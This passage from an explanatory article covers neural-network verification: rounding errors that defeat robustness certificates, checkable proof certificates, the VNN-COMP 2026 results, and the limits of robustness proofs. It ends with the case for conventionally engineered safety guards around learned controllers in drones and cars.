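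An existing certifier does this calculation in exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. Murray still found false certificates, where the rounded network gave different answers for two inputs within the certified distance. For three ordinary image networks, these occurred only at distances of about 0.000002 or less. At the distances researchers normally use for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search starting from ordinary test images found none.

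Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors much larger. The digit network's accuracy hardly changed, from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, but the search disproved 24 of its 9,549 certificates. The search also disproved 7.9 per cent of the certificates for a network that classifies small color photographs. These are minimum figures because the search can miss cases. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for people who trained the network themselves, but a more serious one if they downloaded it from a stranger.

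Murray adds an allowance for rounding to the test. If the allowance in the example is 0.2, the lead must exceed 2.6, so a lead of 2.5 is no longer enough for a certificate. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the search had disproved, and it takes milliseconds per input. Most of the networks lost few certificates, and further measurements recovered most of the larger loss on the color photographs. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is separate, unverified Python code, so it could contain bugs of the kind found in lean-zip's parser.

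A more direct approach is to verify the network's C code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of what this can reveal. In exact arithmetic, x/(1 + |x|) always increases with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for 15 and about 0.93749994 for a number slightly above 15. Adding 1 takes that number past 16, where the representable numbers are twice as far apart, and the denominator rounds up far enough to lower the result.

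General-purpose software verifiers are not yet good at verifying neural-network code. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of such code with known answers. On average, the verifiers were right on 11 per cent and wrong on 3 per cent, and they reached no verdict on the rest.

### Evidence that no counterexample exists

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. When a verifier reports a counterexample, anyone can run the network on that input and see whether the output violates the property. A report that no counterexample exists is harder to check, so some verifiers now produce a certificate with it.

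*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form of certificate, a tree that records every split into cases and gives a proof of contradiction at the end of each branch. The tree for the two-unit network has one split and two branches. On the branch where x is at least 0, the constraints are y = x, x ≤ 1 and y > 1. The certificate contains the number to multiply each constraint by before adding them. Here, multiplying the first two by 1 and adding them gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts the third. The checker only has to multiply and add.

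*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions for this step, so the check involves no rounding even if the solver that found the proof rounded. The difficulty is that proofs can be very large. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), those from Marabou, a verifier that also splits ReLUs into cases, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

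With such a certificate, we no longer have to trust the verifier, but the theorem is still about the ideal network rather than the one the computer runs. *TorchLean* (2026) tries to close both gaps by defining networks in Lean with explicit rules for floating-point arithmetic and checking certificates there. It identifies the remaining assumptions about outside programs that run the network or produce certificates, since it doesn't verify all of them.

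### What verifiers can handle in 2026

An annual competition provides the best comparison of current tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The ACAS Xu problems originally took from seconds to days, and the competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

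The leading tools use a graphics chip to calculate upper and lower bounds for each layer, and split the problem into cases only when the bounds are too loose. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, settled 3,108 problems. The organizers recorded no incorrect results for it, compared with one for the winner and 94 for the fourth-place tool.

The table gives examples of the networks and properties.

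| Network | Number of weights | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around an encoded sentence gets the same class |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is suitable throughout a region of encounters |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label stays the same if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label survives small changes to every pixel |
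| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

A property that lets only one pixel vary can be easy to prove even for a very large network, so the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers because deeper ones would be too hard to verify, and today's language models are far beyond what these tools can verify. Other problems concern the stability of controllers, limits on prediction errors, and whether a larger input always gives a larger output.

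The competition's organizers usually don't know the right answers in advance. A tool gets 10 points for a correct result and loses 150 for a wrong one, but a false claim of proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Some problems therefore have known answers or hidden counterexamples. The competition doesn't require certificates yet, although the organizers want to require them in the long term. SobolBox, one of the entrants, reported 204 properties as proved based on sampling and optimization, and its developer acknowledges that these results are not sound.

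Rounding also complicates the scoring. Earlier rules allowed a small tolerance, so the organizers could in principle accept both a proof of a property and a counterexample to it. Under the 2026 rules, they run each counterexample in a fixed version of the software, and the input must meet the specification exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that many verifiers still assume real-number arithmetic, so the answer in borderline cases depends on the software.

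### Robust is not the same as right

Even a practically sound proof is only as useful as the property it proves. For image classifiers, that property is usually robustness, which means that every image within a given distance of a particular image gets the same label. That label can still be wrong, since a network that answers "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust.

Robustness proofs also cover only images very close to the chosen ones. A car's camera image of a pedestrian tomorrow will not be within 1/255 per pixel of any photograph in a test set. Even these modest guarantees are hard to obtain. The competition includes a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and was trained to be provably robust to changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. It is right on 57 per cent of the test images, and α,β-CROWN could certify its answers on only 35 per cent.

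Useful properties of ACAS Xu are easier to state because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For a network that takes camera images, a specification would have to define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Nobody can write that definition exactly, which is the main reason for training a network.

The competition's sentence classifiers have a similar limit. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof begins with those numbers. If the language model gives a dangerous medical question and a harmless one nearly the same numbers, the proof can't reveal the mistake.

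A learned model can sometimes stand in for the missing specification. In one set of problems, one network generates pictures of a car at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier tries to prove that the estimate is close to the request for every input in a small range. This property is closer to what a driver needs than robustness is. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, and it has practical value only if those pictures show a car at the requested distance.

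### A guard around the network

Engineers who can't specify what a network should recognize may still be able to specify what the whole machine must never do. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, revised 2025) argue for making the system around the learned part responsible for safety, instead of trying to establish that the learned part itself is safe.

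Bloomfield and Rushby start from the limits of testing. A catastrophic failure in a commercial aircraft should happen less than once in a billion hours. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Testing alone would take around 115,000 years to show that a system is reliable enough. Conventional systems need less testing because engineers understand their design thoroughly, but engineers don't understand neural networks well enough for that. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a simple, conventionally engineered guard should monitor the system and take control when necessary.

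Suppose a learned controller flies a drone that must stay within a certain airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can check the drone's position and turn it back at the edge. The guarantee that the drone stays inside doesn't depend on the network, and the specification is a list of coordinates.

The main objection, which Bloomfield and Rushby discuss at length, is that many guards also need to recognize what is around them. If a car's guard uses the same perception system as the rest of the car, it will miss any pedestrian that system misses. A guard that uses only simple sensors avoids this dependence, but it responds crudely and might brake hard for a cardboard box. Emergency braking also does little to prevent collisions from the side, so it can't be the only protection.

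A guard could instead have its own learned perception, but a scene that is hard for the system it guards is likely to be hard for the guard too. If each failed once in 10,000 cases and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million cases, but nobody can validate that independence to the level required.

In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's sensors detected the woman, who was walking with a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A robustness proof for a single image would not have addressed this failure, which arose from how the software combined sensor data over time.

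Bloomfield and Rushby address this with several layers. A guard with learned perception handles most dangers smoothly, and a simple backup acts only in the rare cases that remain. This should reduce unnecessary emergency stops, but the guarantee still depends on the backup, which protects only against dangers it can detect. The approach is therefore convincing for the drone but incomplete for a car on an open street. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. For example, a shuttle bus on a closed track doesn't need sophisticated pedestrian recognition.
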